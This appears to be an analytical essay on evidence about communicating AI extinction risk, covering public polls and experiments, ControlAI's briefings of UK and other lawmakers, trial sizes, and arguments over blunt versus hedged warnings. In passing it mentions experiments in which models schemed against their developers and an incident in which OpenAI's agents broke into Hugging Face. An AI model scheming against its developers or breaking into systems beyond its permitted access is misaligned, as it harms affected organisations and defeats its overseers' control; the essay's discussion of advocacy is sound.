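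These were separate rounds, and people weren't randomly assigned to see counterarguments, so the rounds may have differed in other ways. The idea is still plausible, because someone who has never thought about AI extinction may not have considered any reasons to doubt it, and a list of objections gives them several at once. A reader of AI Impacts' post suggested following each objection with a reply to see whether that cancelled the effect.

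The Harvard event came close to that arrangement, because Soares could answer each of Kestin's objections, and estimates there went up. The audiences were too different for a proper comparison, but the two results together give campaigners a reason to raise the main objections themselves, while they can still answer them.

The appeal to expert opinion was the weakest argument. This surprised AI Impacts, since people who warn about AI in public use it very often. A reader offered a possible explanation: the argument described experts as putting "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, which was lower than most participants' own estimates. Before reading anything, they had put the risk at 24% on average, with a median of 11%.

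The rule for combining an old belief with new evidence, which Vivalt and Coville used for school meals, shows how this would work. Suppose that listeners move a quarter of the way from their own estimate toward the experts' 5%:

- A listener at 24% falls to about 19%.
- A listener at 11% falls to 9.5%.
- A listener at 1% rises to 2%.

The same sentence would reassure a worried listener and alarm a calm one. This is still a guess, because AI Impacts tested only one version of the argument. If it is right, people who began below 5% should have raised their estimates, and a version that quoted 30% should have been much more persuasive. We would expect neither result if listeners distrusted experts. The reader also doubted that the first answers were sincere. People who had named a high number without much thought might have welcomed a lower one from someone who seemed to know.

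A scientist who quotes a probability to a legislator therefore needs some idea of what the legislator already believes about the risk. Hinton's 10–20% would sound alarming to someone who has never considered the question, but it might sound mild to someone who has just read that AI "could kill us all". His comparison with a car that might roll over could help with the second listener. Expert opinion may also count for more in Congress than it did in this poll, since Don Beyer and Debbie Wasserman Schultz both said they take the danger seriously because experts are worried.

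### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about catastrophic risks from AI, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so the three sets would sound alike.

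In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading a few headlines about AI catastrophe made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing one. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. On a ten-point scale, the effect was no longer reliable after they corrected for the number of tests they had run.

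Reading about catastrophe did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, the catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which gave the critics some support. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and it didn't appear again in the larger third experiment.

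*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, argues that the experiments are evidence against extinction stories distracting individuals, but leave open how these stories affect funding, political agendas and regulators' attention. Critics may still be right that the stories distract legislatures, because a committee with a single hearing slot has to choose between two concerns that one person could hold at once.

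People in every group considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones. More surprisingly, when asked how significant each would be if it happened, they rated the two about equally. Some may have scored immediate harms near the top of the scale, leaving little room to rate catastrophic ones higher. Still, campaigners who argue that a small chance of extinction matters because the stakes are so high shouldn't assume that listeners see the stakes as they do.

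### A doomsday packet and a change of wording

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, 97 Americans read a "Doomsday packet" of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society much more negatively. The researchers calculated that the participants' answers were about 147,000 times more likely if views had changed than if they hadn't.

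The readers also lost confidence that testing could make AI safe, but this finding is less certain. The questions about testing were different before and after the reading, so the later answers may have been gloomier because of the wording. The results were inconclusive on whether the reading changed views about humans losing control of AI, the topic closest to the extinction argument. Readers may come to dislike AI more without accepting that it might escape human control.

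The main experiment, with 718 other people, comes closest to testing the effect of style. Hou and colleagues edited neutral articles, keeping the content the same, so that some readers saw AI described in human terms, such as systems that "think" and "make decisions", while others read about patterns and mechanisms. The wording made little or no difference on nearly every measure. The researchers conclude that readers may respond more to a text's substance than to its style.

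That conclusion might not extend to certainty, because replacing "may" with "will" changes the claim itself. But the same method could test this. The Doomsday packet stated that AI capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons", and a researcher could give half the readers a version stating that they certainly will.

Researchers could also vary whether a warning compares AI to nuclear weapons. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analysed objections to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It suggested that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, either because people care more about the other threats or because they don't find the comparison credible, but the data couldn't show whether they did.

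### Extinction against jobs and children

Campaigners need more from listeners than the belief that AI could cause human extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a June 2026 poll in which 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. So some researchers have instead asked which warnings make people want to act.

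Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages, so each message appeared about three times. From each set, respondents picked the messages most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff.

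Messages about jobs came first and those about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, followed by inequality and mental health, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked worst or second-worst in most groups of respondents. Its best result was fourth place, among people aged 18 to 24.

MaxDiff has an advantage over ordinary ratings, because people can't call everything important. But its scores show only how consistently people prefer one message to another, not how many people either would persuade. Suppose a jobs message would get 30 people in 100 to sign a petition and an extinction message would get 28. If everyone noticed this small difference, they would always pick jobs as the strongest and extinction as the weakest, and the scores would be as far apart as possible. There was also no comparison group that saw none of the messages,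 so an extinction message that came last could still be much more persuasive than no message.

With only three messages per theme, a single bad one can drag down the average. This happened to mental health, where one message said "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning people chose the other two as strongest about as often as weakest. Different wording might have raised the extinction theme's average too, though the gap seems too consistent across groups for wording to explain all of it.

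### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. According to terror management theory, people protect themselves from reminders of their own death by dismissing or avoiding them. People also tend to underestimate anything that keeps doubling, which makes a rapid rise to superintelligence feel unrealistic. And they engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives, which is hard with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one.

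The message test didn't examine any of these explanations, because it recorded which messages people chose but not whether they were thinking about death or misjudging growth. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they drew on research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the explanations apply to AI.

Some of their results fit the explanations poorly. If reminders of death put people off, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done badly, but they did better than messages about inequality and mental health. In focus groups, people who talked about children kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, yet the children's theme still came second. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, although many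 of them must be retired. They may have been thinking of their families, which would fit the third explanation, but reading it that broadly would let it fit many other results too.

Trippenbach and colleagues single out "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as a line that people are likely to dismiss out of self-protection. At Harvard, none of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject lowered their estimates after an hour on that theme. They had chosen to come, so they may be unusually willing to think about death. But people at home might also rank extinction last simply because they don't think it will happen. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated catastrophe as much less likely than present harms, and people have little reason to petition against something they don't expect. If that is the main obstacle, better evidence of the danger would help, but if people are protecting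 themselves, it might only frighten them away.

### From preference to petition

A British trial more directly tested willingness to act, and extinction also came last there. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran the trial in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. The results come from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur on the Effective Altruism Forum. On an index of willingness to act after reading about a harm, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

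Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned eight conditions. If the trial followed it, roughly 430 people read about each harm, enough to take a gap between 58 and 14 fairly seriously. Jobs won in the American test but finished well behind the environment in Britain. The American test had no environmental theme, and jobs might have lost to one, given how many Americans are fighting data centres over water and electricity.

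The essay finds the same pattern outside the laboratory. About 300 people joined the biggest protest yet by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town drew more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a protest, so the comparison overstates the data centre campaign's relative support.

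People can also misjudge which tone will motivate them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a climate campaign in which people said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them. When researchers tested different messages on 350,000 Facebook users, urgent ones that told people what to do worked better. Warnings of extinction might likewise work better in practice than in a survey. However, the climate messages that worked also showed floods on people's doorsteps, and campaigners against superintelligence have no comparable picture to show.

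Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with jobs and children and then push for rules that would also guard against catastrophe, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. They admit that the plan could stall. A legislator who hears only about chatbots and teenagers can respond with parental controls and consider the matter closed. They are still hopeful, citing Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew partly out of outrage over the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell and now covers far more than the content she saw. But that law still regulates online services, and a limit on superintelligence would be a much bigger step from the harm that first angered people.

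### When the danger is in the news

The research firm Engagious found a way to make AI catastrophe seem plausible to people who had dismissed it. In July and August 2026 it ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as reasons to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

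For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed real to conservatives as well as liberals.

Focus groups are small, and the firm was looking for a script that would win support for regulation. The improvement also can't be credited to the incident alone, because the firm changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, the new version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by naming *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Still, the result fits AI Impacts' finding that expert opinion was the weakest argument, and it suggests that speakers who can point to an event have less need to sound certain about a forecast.

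The script Engagious recommends begins with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covers Hugging Face, and then catastrophe and the rules that might prevent it. The other script didn't open with extinction either. Participants in the first round supported all six proposed measures, including safety tests and a duty to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives liked these specific measures better than "more regulation" in general. A legislator could therefore find voters willing to back a safety bill without first persuading them that AI might kill everyone.

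## What happened when campaigners briefed lawmakers on extinction?

The script that Engagious recommended for voters brings up catastrophe late. ControlAI, which lobbies UK parliamentarians, raises extinction early in its meetings, and by May 2026 it had collected 125 lawmakers' signatures on a public statement that mentions extinction. This is the most informative evidence on how legislators respond to the extinction warning itself, but it comes from the campaigners' own records, and ControlAI has no results from a milder or less certain message for comparison. The signatures show that many lawmakers will sign a statement that mentions extinction, but not whether mentioning it helped persuade them.

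### Forty-five minutes and a list of names

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started in the autumn of 2024. García Martínez, who runs the campaign's meetings, first looked for parliamentarians interested in AI. That was slow, so the team began cold-emailing members and kept writing to those who didn't answer. García Martínez reports that some members were grateful for the reminders and none were angry.

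Two people from ControlAI usually attend each 45-minute briefing. According to García Martínez, a policy adviser who announces that AI could wipe out humanity invites the question "How so?" and lacks the standing to answer convincingly. ControlAI's advisers therefore quote the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and hand over the list of signatories. They explain who Hinton and Bengio are and point out the heads of the AI companies, while the parliamentarian reads down the page and sometimes remarks on a familiar name, such as Bill Gates.

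The advisers wait until then to explain why these people are worried. They describe how developers grow AI systems rather than program them line by line, and mention experiments in which models schemed against their developers. They also compare AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must first show that they are safe. Near the end, they ask the lawmaker to support the campaign publicly and to suggest a colleague who might be interested. García Martínez learned to mention possible next steps earlier, after one parliamentarian interrupted to say that they could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do.

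An adviser who uses this method can say with complete confidence that these experts signed that statement, because anyone can check it. The adviser doesn't have to sound sure that AI will kill everyone, and García Martínez warns against relying on sounding sure. ControlAI is much less guarded about superintelligence itself, which it says cannot be developed safely. The briefings therefore combine a modest claim about experts with a very confident claim about the technology, and nobody can tell from the results which claim lawmakers responded to.

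Expert opinion was central in these briefings, which is a little surprising because it was the weakest argument in AI Impacts' poll of the public. But a list of names, unlike the poll's version of the argument, contains no low estimate that might reassure people. Parliamentarians may also care more than the public does about who else has signed something.

None of the common objections García Martínez describes is about how certain the adviser sounded. Some parliamentarians suspected that company heads were exaggerating to attract investment. The advisers replied that Hinton and company employees who had risked their shares gave the same warning. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any dangerous project, because "that is what boards are for". A staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for mediocre chicken recipes. The adviser's level of confidence might have made little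 difference to people with these doubts.

### What does a signature mean?

Only the first of the campaign statement's four sentences mentions extinction. In it, the signers note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Few lawmakers who think those people are mistaken would want to sign this, but they could do so without lying, because it only describes what others have said.

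In the second sentence, the signers praise specialised AI for its benefits to growth, innovation and public services. In the third, they make their only confident claim about danger, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They do not hedge it with "could" or "might", but a country's security can be compromised without anyone dying. In the last, they ask the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

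The statement gives no probability or date, so lawmakers can sign it whether they put the risk of extinction at 1% or 90%. A signature is good evidence that a lawmaker is willing to be seen taking the subject seriously, but it doesn't show a confident view of the risk. The request is also milder than ControlAI's own aim, an international ban on superintelligence.

García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, recalls showing an early version of the campaign's statement to several staffers and MPs. They all said that nobody would sign a text with the word "extinction" in it, and García Martínez sometimes believed them. They were wrong. This is the campaign's clearest result, because even a modest number of signatures disproves the claim that nobody would sign.

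Campaigners should be careful about concluding more than that. The staffers may have been right that the word "extinction" puts people off, but wrong about how many. If 70% of the lawmakers would have signed a version about "serious risks" and 50% signed the actual one, ControlAI would have lost two of every seven signatures by using the word, yet the campaign would still seem to have proved the sceptics wrong. On the other hand, a version without the word might have attracted less notice and fewer signatures.

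The insiders' mistake shows that people in Parliament can misjudge what their colleagues will sign, much as American politicians misjudged their constituents' views. Other campaigners who soften a message on a staffer's advice may be relying on an equally poor guess.

### One in three, then nearly one in two

ControlAI's success rate appears to have risen over time, but the published figures count different things.

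| Date | Meetings | UK signatories | Share who signed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 parliamentarians briefed | Not stated | 1 in 3 of those briefed | García Martínez |
| February 2026 | 140 introductory briefings, 14 of them with staffers only | Over 100 | Not stated | García Martínez |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 meetings | 125 | 48.5% of those who weren't already supporters | lgonza |

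The last row comes from an Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author, who are allies of ControlAI. Its 48.5% success rate excludes the many people who signed by email without a meeting, or in person before their meeting started. Dividing all 125 signatories by the 160 meetings would include them and give 78%, which is far too high. Even if all 160 meetings were with different lawmakers who hadn't yet signed, only about 78 would have signed after a briefing. The other 47 or so, more than a third of the signatories, were not persuaded by a briefing.

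The stricter way of counting can't explain why the rate rose from one in three to nearly one in two, because leaving out lawmakers who had already signed lowers the rate. Suppose ControlAI meets 100 lawmakers, of whom 10 had already signed and 40 sign afterwards. The rate is 50% if everyone is counted and 44% (40 out of 90) if the earlier signers are left out.

Time is a more likely explanation. Some lawmakers ControlAI briefed in spring 2025 had probably not decided by mid-May and signed later. Those it met over the next year may also have been readier to sign. If the 48.5% refers to about 140 people, about 68 of them signed. Subtracting the 23 from the first 70 leaves 45 from the second 70, or 64%. The newer group's rate would be lower if some of those 45 were early contacts who took months to decide.

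### Colleagues, news and the people who said yes

García Martínez gives the main reason to expect a rising rate. The first ten supporters were the hardest to get because nobody wanted to go first. The number then grew steadily with each round of briefings to 40 or 50. After that, supporters introduced ControlAI to their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and lawmakers joined more readily when they saw people they trusted on the list.

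In these conditions, a briefing can become more successful without any change in its wording. Suppose that 30 of every 100 lawmakers would sign after a briefing regardless of who else had signed, and another 20 would sign only once 40 colleagues had. The same briefing would win signatures from 30% of the lawmakers briefed before that point and 50% of those briefed after it. A campaigner who had started to sound more confident or to hedge more in the meantime might credit the change in tone.

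The campaign has gained signatures more slowly since December 2025, although García Martínez writes that its message is now spreading faster and faster. By mid-May 2025, about 25 lawmakers had signed, one in three of those briefed. The total passed 100 in December, a gain of roughly 11 a month, and reached 125 in May 2026, a gain of about 5 a month. ControlAI may have run out of easy recruits, or it may have shifted its effort from collecting signatures to arguing for a ban. Parliamentary speeches and articles could have multiplied even as the list grew more slowly.

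Events outside Parliament were also changing lawmakers' views. García Martínez mentions sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI's progress, and the incidents of July 2026 added to these.

The success rates also leave out lawmakers who never agreed to a meeting. If ControlAI had approached 1,000 lawmakers, met 140 and signed up 68, it would have won over 49% of those it met but 7% of those it approached. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the argument than those who don't. Some already thought AI was important, such as Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, who is listed as a supporter in ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*.

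Party made little difference among the lawmakers who met ControlAI. García Martínez had expected Labour and Conservative meetings to feel different, but found that a background in computer science or an interest in environmental problems mattered more. Although this is an impression rather than a count, it suggests that the subject was less partisan in Westminster than it had become in Washington.

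### Beyond the first signature

ControlAI also counts the speeches, articles and major interviews in which lawmakers refer to AI extinction or to preventing superintelligence after a briefing, according to Miotti, Amadori and Alfour's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*. When the campaign had around 120 UK supporters, the count was 21. Some lawmakers may have been counted more than once, so at most about one supporter in six had made such a public statement.

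These declarations are better evidence of conviction than signatures, because each lawmaker has to choose the words. For example, Hunt, a peer, argued for an international pause in his February 2026 article *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He quoted Dario Amodei, the head of MI5, the UK's AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report, mostly on what "could" happen or on the worst case, and gave no probability of his own. He was firm about what governments should do but relied on people with more authority for the frightening claims. ControlAI's advisers open their briefings in a similar way.

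Miotti and colleagues believe that lawmakers' main problem is ignorance, and that one honest conversation is often enough to win a lawmaker's support. They were asking donors for $50 million a year at the time, so they had a reason to present the method as reliable and easy to expand. Their figures are compatible with the claim for about half the people who accept a meeting, but the other half didn't sign after the same conversation.

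Under its plan, ControlAI counts only declarations about extinction or superintelligence, and treats staff time spent promoting concerns such as job losses or AI ethics as a failure. This keeps the organisation focused, but it leaves no milder message to compare, so ControlAI can't learn from its own records whether another message would have won support from more lawmakers.

### Eight other campaigns

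There was no comparison message, so the next best option is to compare ControlAI's campaign with others. In a post, lgonza and a co-author compared it with eight other UK campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI supplied some of the data and was able to comment on a draft, and the writers recommend giving it more money. They disclose their ties and invite criticism.

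Six of the eight campaigns recruited members of Parliament or of similar bodies. The yearly figures below are simple averages from the numbers in the post.

| Campaign | What lawmakers agreed to | Lawmakers | Time | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signing a motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 |
| ControlAI | Signing the statement on AI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 |
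| People's Pledge | Backing a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 |
| Zero Hour | Backing a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signing letters against net zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | 17 |
| Results UK | Joining cross-party groups | Over 375 | 40 years | 9 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Supporting broad environmental principles | Over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 |

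The other two campaigns are harder to compare. One signed up 1,152 local councillors to a pledge on Palestine in two months, and the other, run by Greenpeace, collected pledges from voters rather than lawmakers.

ControlAI comes second in the table, but its rank depends on who counts as a lawmaker. Of its 125 signatories, 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and the other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. ControlAI therefore recruited about 46 MPs, or 35 a year. Zero Hour recruited 192 MPs, also at 35 a year, and the People's Pledge recruited MPs more than twice as fast. Counting MPs separately matters because peers never face voters and so risk less by taking an unusual public stance.

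ControlAI's average also depends on the start date. lgonza counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first requests for support to September. Counting from September lowers the average from 94 to 75 a year.

In ControlAI's favour, its cause was much less familiar. Zero Hour began after Parliament had already declared a climate emergency, and a poll had found 61% support for an EU referendum before the People's Pledge started. ControlAI also had only about three people working on Parliament, compared with an estimated 10 to 20 for the Big Ask. On the other hand, lgonza rates the commitment ControlAI asks for as "high", the same as Zero Hour's, even though Zero Hour asked lawmakers to back a particular bill and ControlAI's statement doesn't name one.

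The comparison suggests that a small team recruited lawmakers to a strange new cause about as fast as some well-known campaigns had recruited them to familiar ones. We can learn little from this about the effect of tone, because the campaigns also differed in subject, decade, budget and method.

### When the request became a ban

In September 2026, ControlAI's supporters made a much stronger request. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to prohibit superintelligence. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

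By May, 93 members of the same two houses had signed the milder statement. More than 70 backed an outright ban, which suggests that the stronger request didn't put off most potential supporters. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face since then, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was in the news that week, so some of the 70 might have refused if asked in the spring.

The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November, but bills from individual members rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave this one little chance without government backing. By lgonza's count, ministers also met AI companies and their allies at least 530 times between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and ControlAI about once. Campaigners have won over backbenchers, but not yet the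 government, which controls the legislative timetable.

Burnham sounded alarmed by November. He told a committee of MPs that the AI Security Institute believed, but was not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, but Burnham cited the government's own experts. He treated the matter as urgent while acknowledging their uncertainty.

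### Staffers in Washington

The earliest detailed account of such meetings is *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath. In May and June 2023, Orpheus, a Center for AI Safety employee writing under a pseudonym, held 50 to 70 meetings with US congressional staffers, most of them junior or mid-level. Orpheus and hath report that a short mass email was enough to arrange the meetings, a few months after ChatGPT had made AI a fashionable subject that few offices understood.

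Most staffers had no firm opinion about extinction, though Orpheus had expected them to laugh at the idea. Some were already worried about AI like Skynet, which tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Staffers seldom planned to do anything about the risk, and a common reaction was relief that somebody else was working on it. About 10% of offices said their member was very interested and might help with legislation. Orpheus counted only about four staffers, or 6–8% of the meetings, who both cared a lot about extinction and could help advance a bill.

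These staffers heard a gentler message than ControlAI's. Orpheus spoke of global security risks and listed loss of control among other dangers without stressing it. Comparing Orpheus's four allies with ControlAI's one in three can't settle whether bluntness works better, because the campaigns differed in country, year and audience. The outcomes also differ, since a staffer who becomes a strong ally has done more than a peer who signs a statement. Staffers can't take a public stance for their member, and Orpheus wasn't asking anyone to sign anything. Orpheus did conclude afterwards that it should have emphasised loss of control more and brought a draft bill, because staffers kept asking for one.

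Later campaigners in Washington have been more direct. Volunteers from PauseAI met congressional staffers in 2026 to ask for a treaty with China to halt the most advanced AI, and for public statements on extinction. *reflections on pausecon 2026* describes the meetings as promising but hard to evaluate. ControlAI, which asks for a global ban, reports more than 100 briefings of members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. According to Miotti and colleagues, the group had met 18 of the 535 members in person. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that by September 2026 the group had shared a draft bill with offices in both parties.

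Canada is a better test of whether the British results depended on a few gifted advisers. One employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 Canadian lawmakers in about half a year, and Parliament held several hearings on AI's risks. By August 2026, more than 30 Canadian lawmakers supported ControlAI's campaign. If they were all among the roughly 100 the employee had met by May, about 30% had signed up, close to the early British rate. The Canadian campaign calls for a ban on superintelligence, which also suggests that a strong request need not ruin a briefing. Canadian lawmakers could see that dozens of British lawmakers had already given their support, which may have helped.

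### How many lawmakers would a fair test need?

ControlAI could find out whether its tone matters by choosing at random which lawmakers hear which version of a briefing. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the number needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who sign after each version. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If 33% sign after one version and 38% after the other, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.2211 + 0.2356) / 0.0025, or about 1,430.

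| Share who sign after each version | Lawmakers per group | Lawmakers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 33% and 38% | 1,430 | 2,860 |
| 33% and 43% | 365 | 730 |
| 33% and 48% | 165 | 330 |

lgonza puts ControlAI's signatories at 8.9% of all UK parliamentarians, which implies a total of roughly 1,400. That may be somewhat low, since the two houses at Westminster have about that many members on their own. Either way, a trial that could detect a difference of five points would need far more lawmakers than the country has, and every one of them would have to accept a meeting.

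ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries by August 2026. If it had randomly given each lawmaker one of two versions of the briefing, it could have detected a difference of 15 points, since the smallest detectable gap would have been about 14 points, such as 33% against 47%. With only the 126 UK parliamentarians it had briefed by February, the smallest detectable gap would have been about 24 points.

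The same arithmetic limits what campaigners can learn from experience. An adviser who tries a new opening on 20 lawmakers and signs up nine instead of the usual seven has learned almost nothing, because chance would often produce that difference. García Martínez recommends keeping about 80% of a pitch the same, experimenting with the rest and watching what resonates. This may well weed out confusing examples, but it can't show whether sounding more certain gains or loses a few signatures for every hundred lawmakers briefed.

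Introductions between colleagues would make a trial even harder. A lawmaker who heard the hedged version might sign because a friend who heard the confident version had signed, which would make the measured difference between the versions smaller. ControlAI could assign whole groups of colleagues to the same version, but it would then need even more lawmakers.

García Martínez also insists on telling every audience the same thing. A trial could largely respect that rule by varying only which of two true quotations the adviser reads first. Half the lawmakers could start with Hinton's admission that nobody really knows the odds, and the other half with his warning against assuming that they are tiny. Both groups would hear both remarks before the adviser asks for a signature.

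## Should advocates speak bluntly or hedge?

No campaign has run a randomized test of two versions of its warning on lawmakers, so advocates argue about tone from anecdotes and principle. The best-known case for bluntness is Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), an essay he published about two and a half months before his book with Yudkowsky. In it, he told people who work on AI policy that many of them were being cowardly. The disagreement in the comments was partly about what persuades legislators and partly about what a speaker who isn't sure can honestly say, which evidence about persuasion can't settle.

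### Three claims about listeners

Soares argues that if advocates act as if it were shameful to believe that AI will kill everyone, listeners will tend to treat the belief as shameful too, and that if advocates act as if the threat is obvious and serious, listeners are more likely to take it seriously. He also thinks advocates have no need to be embarrassed, because Nobel laureates, the heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers in the field have raised the same concern.

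Soares also claims that advocates waste the meeting when they raise milder worries. People who fear superintelligence often talk to legislators about something they consider more palatable, such as terrorists using AI to make bioweapons. Soares says this at best draws no attention to the real problem, and at worst stops a legislator who was beginning to think about superintelligence. He says it also makes the next visit harder, because an advocate who talked only about bioweapons last year now has to explain that everyone is going to die.

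Finally, he claims that a mild request makes a grave warning look "fishy". A legislator might wonder why people who really believed that everyone was about to die would ask companies for annual reports. The legislator may then look for another motive, such as a wish to protect big companies from small competitors.

Soares suspects that advocates misjudge how blunt warnings will be received because they confuse "I would be uncomfortable saying this" with "this would go over badly". ControlAI's experience fits that suspicion, since insiders wrongly predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

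In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online companion, Soares adds two arguments that don't depend on how listeners react. He argues that rules against deepfakes or bioterrorism would do little to stop superintelligence, and that there may not be time to spend years leading people from familiar worries to unfamiliar ones. Both arguments depend on his view of the danger, and an advocate who expects superintelligence in 2050 has time to start with more familiar worries.

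Soares says in a footnote that his advice is about content rather than tone, though many readers took the essay as advice to sound more certain. He accepts that people who seem arrogant or overconfident can cause a backlash. In his example of courage, an advocate tells a senator "you don't have to agree with me", states the belief plainly, offers to explain the reasons and suggests working together on other things meanwhile. He is therefore mainly defending bluntness rather than expressed confidence, although his claim about embarrassment does concern manner.

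Soares's test is whether the speaker has plainly named the main problem and how bad they think it is. "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death" passes. Someone who thinks the danger is substantial fails if they say that it deserves attention even if the chance is very small. Soares would even credit an AI developer who says that nobody should be allowed to race toward superintelligence, but that their own company is racing because it expects to do it better than the next one. He considers that statement courageous, though he finds the conduct a bit cowardly.

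### A dinner and seven replies

Soares's main anecdote is about a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest warning they gave was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that self-improving AI would lead to a superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", and said this could start in as little as three years. The guests later told Soares they were surprised. He says they have been blunter in meetings since, and the results seem good to him.

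The official held this view before anyone at the table spoke bluntly, so the story is good evidence that advocates can underestimate a legislator, but no evidence that bluntness changes a legislator's mind. The guests could also have learned his view by asking him. People have suggested to Soares that officials at such dinners just say what they think their supporters want to hear, and he isn't free to share the details that might answer this objection.

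He can share the responses to advance copies of the book, which does not try to soften its message. He explains fairly openly how he and Yudkowsky collected the responses.

| Whom they approached | What happened |
|---|---|
| Famous people, by cold email | Few replied |
| Media personalities | A whole group said they don't really endorse books, and many of these offered interviews instead |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
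| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, though some gave private praise |
| About seven national security professionals | Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time |
| People they could reach through a distant personal connection | Almost all thought the issue important, and most endorsed the book |

Soares considers this "pretty solid evidence" that people are ready to hear about the danger if advocates speak bluntly. The national security result is striking, but the sample is small. Even if he had picked the seven people at random, five strong endorsements would be compatible with a true rate from about 29% to 96%. He also had no gentler book for comparison, and a gentler one might have won over all seven. Elected officials, who matter most here, mostly declined, and none of the members of Congress who had praised the book in private would yet do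 so in public.

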